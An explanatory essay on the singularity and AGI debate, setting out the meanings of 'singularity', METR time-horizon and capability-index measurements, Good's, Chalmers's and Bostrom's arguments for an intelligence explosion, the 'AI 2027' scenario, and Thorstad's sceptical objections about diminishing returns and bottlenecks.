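# The dispute over the singularity and the arrival of AGI: the case for a break with the past, the sceptics' arguments, and the record of earlier predictions

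## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. Most accounts of it begin with machines that design better machines, and in the autumn of 2026 some of the people who run AI laboratories said that this had started. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own next generation. His co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, went further and told economists and bankers at an IMF meeting that "the singularity is here". In November, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit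 that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly thanks to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Among the critics, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* called the latest warnings of human extinction "nothing new", and the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, called them "hardly new". The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, since a person can believe that AI research is speeding up without believing that it will kill anyone.

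### Three senses of "singularity"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "singularity". In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people were treating three separate ideas as one. He called them the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and runaway improvement would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

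Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took up Good's runaway but drew a different conclusion from it, calling the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he had noticed that his fellow novelists could no longer extrapolate very far without reaching something they could not imagine. The term comes from physics, where the equations stop making sense at a singularity; *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, likens it to dividing by zero. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He counted large networks, brain-computer interfaces and improved human biology as possible routes to it, as well as computer programs, but the result had to be superhuman. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken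 of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann had only meant ordinary progress getting faster, which in Vinge's view would on its own bring more riches than anyone could properly absorb.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that capability grows exponentially because each generation of technology helps to make the next. In his view, any single technology eventually levels off, but another takes over, as transistors did when vacuum tubes stopped getting faster and cheaper. He extrapolated from this growth to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, by which time he expected a thousand dollars to buy a billion times the computing power of all the human brains of 2005. He repeated both dates in 2024.

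Yudkowsky pointed out that these ideas support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. For example, someone might use Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the technology of 2099. That would contradict Vinge's view that we can't predict what minds smarter than ours will do, and Good's view that progress should depart from the old curve once machines are doing the inventing.

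So one can accept one sense and reject the others. Kurzweil's curve could continue for decades without an intelligence explosion. A machine smarter than every human might be unable to improve itself much, yet still be as opaque to us as Vinge feared. And an explosion could happen without making everything after it unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of Vinge's thesis with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does. But even a weak player who can't predict its moves can be quite sure that it will win.

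People were still mixing the senses of "singularity" in 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that the singularity had arrived, and described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's sense than to Vinge's. Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, then told bankers that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, bringing great wealth and potentially great peril. Clark could not make that forecast if we had already reached Vinge's horizon, where our models stop working.

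### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and small changes in the definition affect which systems qualify. Prospect gives the typical definition as the ability to do *any* cognitive task at least as well as the average person, while The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes systems that outperform people on *most* tasks. A system that beats everyone at nine tasks in ten but fails badly at the tenth would be AGI only under the newspaper's definition. Prospect's critic objects more fundamentally that the tasks that end up counting are those engineers can grade and companies can sell, and that empathy is left out.

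Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

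Recursive self-improvement is the term that causes the most trouble, because Anthropic has used it in two ways. In June 2026 its *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and said, "We are not there yet". In September Amodei applied it to AI's growing contribution to building the next generation, and said that this was starting to happen across the industry. Neither statement is false on its own definition. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, and the adjective removes most of the ambiguity. The broad sense is more convenient. It covers AI doing the work of building better AI, whether or not people are still involved and whether or not the process runs away.

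Recursive self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of about the same size. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) makes the explosion part of the definition, describing AI that "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities", but self-improvement can also level off. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system allows it to find *k* more. If *k* is 0.8, the first improvement leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, then 0.51, and the total, including the first, approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The system has usefully improved itself without an explosion. If *k* is 1.2, the tenth round of further improvements adds about six, and the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky stated the same condition, that *k* must stay above 1, when he compared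 an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction.

There may also be more than one loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves the design of chips, and AI that improves the factories that make them. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. An explosion could in principle run on software alone. If that loop were too weak, an explosion might still run on software and chip design together, or it might require all three.

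### How people measure the pace

Two yardsticks come up constantly in this dispute. The first is the time horizon, which METR made popular: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

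p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with *h* equal to two hours and *b* equal to 1 would complete half of the tasks that take people two hours, 80% of those that take half an hour, and 11% of those that take sixteen hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended.

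According to Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the 50% horizon on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over 3 in a year, compared with 8 for doubling every four months and 16 for every three.

The other measure is a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Because different models are tested on different benchmarks, the index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. It puts both on one scale, set so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

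Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy exam and 12% on a hard one. In the simplest version of the scale, the score is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so A's ability is 2 points above the easy exam's difficulty and 2 points below the hard exam's. Model B takes only the hard exam and model C only the easy one, and each scores 50%. B and C have no exam in common, but A's scores show that the exams are 4 points apart, so B's ability is 4 points higher than C's.

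The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so calling one model "twice as capable" as another has no meaning. Saying that models are "improving twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which is not obvious. METR's headline result is a comparison of rates. The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks". This limits the result, since much of research is working out what the task is.

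In this debate, a discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose an index has risen 10 points a year. A new model that arrives a year later and scores 10 points higher is on trend, while one that scores 60 points higher is a discontinuity, because it delivers six years of progress in one. If the index instead starts rising by 20 points a year, the trend has become steeper, and METR's finding looks like this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers even that momentous. She works at METR, though not on the assessment, and thinks Anthropic has already met its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is roughly a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. She adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation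 depends heavily on that condition, and a single doubling can't show whether it holds.

### Four positions

People who expect a break with the past believe that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that this loop will make it far more capable than humans within years. The world would then change faster than it did with steam or electricity, and the history of those technologies would be a poor guide.

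Others call this argument naive about intelligence and growth because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can raise on its own. They argue that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and that hardware, data and slow experiments limit how fast even a very intelligent machine could improve.

Another group regards AI as a normal technology, meaning a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, that ends up in use across most of the economy. In their view, AI's effects may be very large but will depend on its spread through firms, households and institutions. This process, called diffusion, has usually taken decades.

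Finally, some sceptics say that people have predicted thinking machines and the end of the world many times before, and that the poor record of those predictions should make us discount the latest one.

The last of these is an argument from base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares the new case. The result depends heavily on which class one picks. AI looks like another false alarm when compared with prophecies of doom, but like a large, slow change when compared with general-purpose technologies. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, suspects that people choose comparisons such as the arms race and fascism for comfort, because the first was managed and the second was defeated. That is a good reason to distrust particular analogies, though it doesn't by itself show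 that the present case is unprecedented.

The only direct contradiction is between a break within years and a normal technology that takes decades. Someone who finds the argument for an explosion naive can also regard AI as a normal technology, and many sceptics do. But it is also possible to reject the explosion and still expect a break, if ordinary work by human engineers takes AI past human level without a self-improvement loop. The old story is compatible with all of these views, because it concerns the record of the people making such claims, not how the machines work. Even TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column in its favour, grants that alarms from AI's own makers are new.

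A sceptic can also believe that AI matters a great deal. Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, observes that each claim about imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments attack only the speed and the scale. Someone could therefore expect AI to remake the economy by 2070 but firmly doubt that it will do so by 2030. Prospect's critic would reject even that position, because he considers general intelligence as the industry defines it "scientifically meaningless" and sees no point in asking how fast anyone is approaching it.

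## The case that advanced AI will break with the past

The case for a break with the past starts from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
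4. People designed that machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can likewise design one better than itself.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good left the fourth and fifth steps implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out in *The Singularity* (2010). The fourth follows easily from the earlier steps, but the fifth doesn't. Good defined the first machine as a better designer than the people who made it. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, but the next improvement may be harder to find, and no definition guarantees that the second machine can find it.

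### From AI to AI++

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises so that an opponent can see exactly what to deny. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

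Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. It doesn't matter here whether the simulation would be conscious, since Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour.

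The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Some methods can't be extended to reach higher intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses, and a more accurate simulation of a brain still only simulates that brain. Machine learning is different because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise looks safer now than it did in 2010.

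The third premise carries the weight. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1^*n*. It takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level, or 12 if each step is 50%. But Chalmers also considers what happens if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Then the total is

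1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started.

Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish like this. He says that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. This example isn't very strong, because many people built the computer and they were working on a new problem, whereas the worry about diminishing returns concerns what happens after the easier improvements have run out. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad uses this worry to argue against the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate and so break with human history.

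METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some evidence on a small part of the thesis. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So a better model did make people better at a piece of AI engineering. But the pilot can't test proportionality, because there is no agreed scale for measuring how much more intelligent Fable 5 is. The speed-up also doesn't show that Fable 5 let people achieve results that were previously out of reach.

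Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion works even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. It can start from any ability that amplifies itself, as programming would if systems that are better at it could write systems that are better still. Other abilities would rise too, to the extent that they correlate with programming, and he finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An explosion in programming ability alone might leave much of life unchanged, so people who expect a break with the past also have to expect these correlations to hold.

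### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, so if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, the argument fails. A critical account of one of his talks, published by the technology think tank IEET, took the phrase to cover anything that might get in the way. That reading, which Chalmers's paper excludes, would reduce the argument to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

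A shortage of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers admits that it could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the ability. Suppose a laboratory's AI has good ideas for its successor, but the laboratory doesn't have enough chips to test them. One could describe the AI as a capable designer in bad circumstances or as a system that can't improve itself. Whether Chalmers's conclusion holds depends on which description one chooses.

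The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, so the argument doesn't give a forecast until someone estimates how likely they are. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines choosing not to continue. The speed limits that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be a defeater of this kind, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect no explosion.

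### How centuries became years

Chalmers's timetable was slow. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, and in 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The view that Williams described in November 2026 has the same direction but a much shorter timetable. He divides it into three claims:

| Claim | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|
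| Imminent self-improvement | AI does most of the work of building better AI, and progress speeds up | Within a few years |
| Imminent superintelligence | AI far surpasses the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Soon after that |
| Imminent transformation | Superintelligence radically changes the world | Very shortly after it arrives, where electricity took decades |

Chalmers's argument supports the direction of the first two claims but not their speeds, and it barely addresses how quickly the wider world would change. Each later claim also depends on the one before it. Someone who gives the first a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the one before it holds, should give all three together only about 34%.

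One old argument does bear on speed. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if the designers of computers were themselves programs running on computers. Suppose they need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the hardware. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the total approaches

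2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed passes every finite limit within four years. Physics doesn't allow that, but Chalmers thinks it unlikely that the human brain is close to the physical limits, which would leave a lot of room for speed to increase before the process stopped. The designers only have to become faster, not more intelligent. However, the argument assumes that only their thinking takes time, whereas building a chip factory takes about as long no matter how fast they think.

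### The argument from trends

Most of the confidence that this will happen within years comes from extrapolating trends, above all the trend in METR's time horizon. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its latest readings, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose we start at 16 hours and assume that the 50% horizon doubles every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

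log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

At four months per doubling, that takes 13 to 14 months. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach a 50% horizon of a working month around early summer 2027, and a working year of 2,000 hours after seven doublings, in autumn 2028. These dates matter because much AI research consists of projects that take people weeks or months.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the horizon doubles every three months, it will reach a working month in ten months, but if it doubles every seven months, that will take almost two years. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change alone brings the working month about two months closer.

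METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of the slowdown that would suggest an S-curve. The trend could still change in either direction. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A company can increase its spending on something tenfold when it is 2% of the budget, but not when it is half. If AI does more and more of the research, however, the doubling time should shorten.

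Forecasters have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts made when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but within a month the researcher felt the forecasts were much too conservative.

The starting point is uncertain as well. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more doublings than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The long trend is much more certain than any single estimate, so it is reasonable to believe in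 rapid growth and still distrust a forecast for a particular summer.

The extrapolation also depends on METR's tasks being representative of real work, which is the weaker assumption. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. The people METR times are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

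METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. This result counts against the extrapolation in particular, because deciding what to test is part of the research that AI would have to take over.

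Results from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two led its capabilities index.

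People who trust the trend can answer that a gap like this only causes a delay, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the assumed pace. This holds only if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. So AI is quickly getting better at real research, but the summer of 2027 looks much too early for a horizon of one working month on research in general.

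Another trend gives dates similar to those from the time-horizon calculation. Benjamin Todd, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead the research by mid-2027, and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But his forecast also assumes that recent growth will continue and that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

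### The loop in "AI 2027"

A horizon of a month wouldn't amount to an explosion without the feedback loop of AI building better AI. The best-known detailed account of that loop is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can do AI research. The scenario tracks a progress multiplier, which is how much faster the company finds better algorithms than it would without AI. At a multiplier of 4, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in three months.

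AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Its early agents mostly write code, and they make algorithmic progress about 50% faster. In the spring of 2027 the company has a system that codes as well as its best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is still only about 4 times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding was just one of the things holding research back. By the autumn a new system is better than people at research as a whole, including choosing experiments. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and algorithmic progress becomes about 50 times as fast, so a year's worth takes a week. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

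The scenario already allows for severe bottlenecks. Fifty thousand coders at 30 times normal speed amount to 1.5 million at normal speed, yet they only quadruple the pace of research. The increase from 4 to 50 times the normal pace comes from automating judgment about which experiments are worth running. The objection that writing code isn't the same as doing research therefore carries less weight, because the scenario already assumes this. It is most open to challenge on judgment, where METR found models weakest. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, whereas Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold.

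### A century in a decade

"AI 2027" is mainly about reaching superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of progress in the rest of science and technology in a decade. Their argument rests mostly on the number of researchers.

Human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year, which is slow because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. The computing power companies use to run models grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the work each unit of it can do at a given level of ability grows about tenfold. This growth hardly affects science until AI can replace human researchers, at which point total research effort starts growing at AI's rate.

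Suppose AI contributes as much research effort as all human scientists together, one unit each. If human effort grows by 4% a year and AI's grows 25-fold, the total rises from 2 units to about 26 after a year, a thirteenfold increase. Human effort alone would take a century to grow fiftyfold, but at AI's rate this would take less than a year and a half. The claim that AI could bring a century's progress in a decade therefore leaves plenty of room for AI's growth to slow, for ideas to become harder to find and for experiments that can't be sped up.

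MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Even if AI systems never got much better than good human scientists, research effort would still grow enormously if their numbers kept multiplying. The argument is more open to challenge on how much the extra researchers could achieve. A million more biologists couldn't finish a five-year clinical trial in six months, and they would have to compete for the same laboratories to test their ideas. Extra researchers would help most in mathematics and software, where most of the work is thinking and computing.

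Progress at ten times the usual speed would also be hard to govern. The first test of an atomic bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months.

### Why AI might not be like electricity

The main reason to think AI differs from electricity is that AI can itself invent. Electricity changed factories and homes, but people still had to invent the motors, the appliances and the new ways of arranging a factory floor. The supply of inventors grew only as fast as population and education allowed. But if an AI system can invent, a company can make as many copies of it as its computers can run, and the system can invent a better AI system. That is why Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make.

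Earlier technologies also helped people invent things, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Progress didn't explode, because people still had to do an essential part of the work. If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times faster. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. So most of the difference between AI and electricity depends on automating the last few per cent.

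AI has clearly begun to do some of the work of invention. Williams cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026 and others have since verified independently. But a person still took part in that work, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its own research. If people remain central, AI will be a very powerful research tool, and the history of earlier research tools will still be a fair guide. If AI can take over the rest of the work, there is no close historical parallel, because no earlier technology could replace the people who were improving it.

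## The case that the singularity argument is naive

People who call the singularity argument naive can accept that machines could match human intelligence, and mostly object to the claims about what would happen next. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, calls the theory fundamentally a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* attacks that claim. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect them to then become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people within a short time.

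A singularity would require very fast growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Many accounts of the singularity therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

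In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population became infinite in 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. So a singularity requires fast growth that lasts while intelligence increases many times over, not just fast growth now.

### Thorstad's five reasons

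Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before one looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. The claim that machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they exceed us as much as we exceed mice seems extraordinary in this sense. But how improbable it is initially depends on the reference class, and the principle doesn't help to choose one. The principle also has much less force against smaller claims. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier needs careful measurement, but not the kind of evidence that Bostrom's curve would need.

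He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and later catches take longer. In medicine, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that AI would avoid one cause of this decline, the growing amount of time human researchers must spend learning what others already know. But he thinks the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder, which replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change.

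This reason has a lot of evidence, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Moore's law held for decades, even though each doubling took more research effort than the last, because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI could do the research, companies could add effort by running more copies of it. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and Thorstad doesn't estimate this for AI.

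Ramez Naam, whom the essayist Gwern quotes, illustrated the worry with numbers. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that a human team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. He concluded that this AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That looks too pessimistic. The 70% is √2/2, which is right only if a designer of ability 1 can build nothing better than a mind of intelligence 1. But the team has ability 1 and built a mind of intelligence 2, so it solved a problem of difficulty 4. In the same time, an AI with twice the team's ability could solve a problem of difficulty 8, and so build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next two would reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4. There is still no explosion, but the last machines are close to four times as intelligent as the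 original team.

Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software might also have little room to improve if today's best algorithms are already close to the best possible, though he gives no evidence that they are. He argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he makes the stronger claim that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion, which doesn't follow. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new physical experiments, and suggests that AI might then progress only 50 times faster. That number is a guess, but the example shows how a process can lose 95% of its potential speed to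 bottlenecks and still be extremely fast.

Any growth must eventually run into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely produces heat that engineers struggle to remove. However, a limit only rules out superintelligence if it lies close to the human level. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that anything with limits is safe, and points out that a supernova's heat is finite but still dangerous. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and a large data centre uses millions of times more. This comparison doesn't explain how to turn the extra power into intelligence, but it makes a limit just above the human level seem unlikely.

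Thorstad's remaining reason is that capability grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power, but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

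But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow tenfold each decade. Nothing about chess makes one description more correct than the other. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon is now one.

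A narrower form of his point still holds, because time horizons grew while companies were spending exponentially more on computing. According to research on scaling laws, a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computing used to train it. If the exponent were 0.1, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing. Progress that relies on such increases will slow when nobody can pay for the next one, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

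### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that a single early case can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. This second criticism weakens the example more than the thesis, since Chalmers can restate the argument in terms of design ability. He would then need evidence, which Turing's case doesn't provide, that better designers keep building proportionately better designers.

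Bostrom's argument has more moving parts. He calls the design effort that goes into a system, weighted by its quality, "optimization power", and the effort needed for each unit of improvement "recalcitrance". This gives

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Suppose that AI does all the design work, so that optimization power equals the system's intelligence *I*. In suitable units, there are then several possibilities:

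- If recalcitrance is constant, d*I*/d*t* = *I*, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, d*I*/d*t* = 1, and intelligence grows in a straight line.

Bostrom used a version of Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance falls. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that the effort rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that capacity isn't the same as intelligence. I think he is clearly right about the history, which removes the main support for hyperbolic growth.

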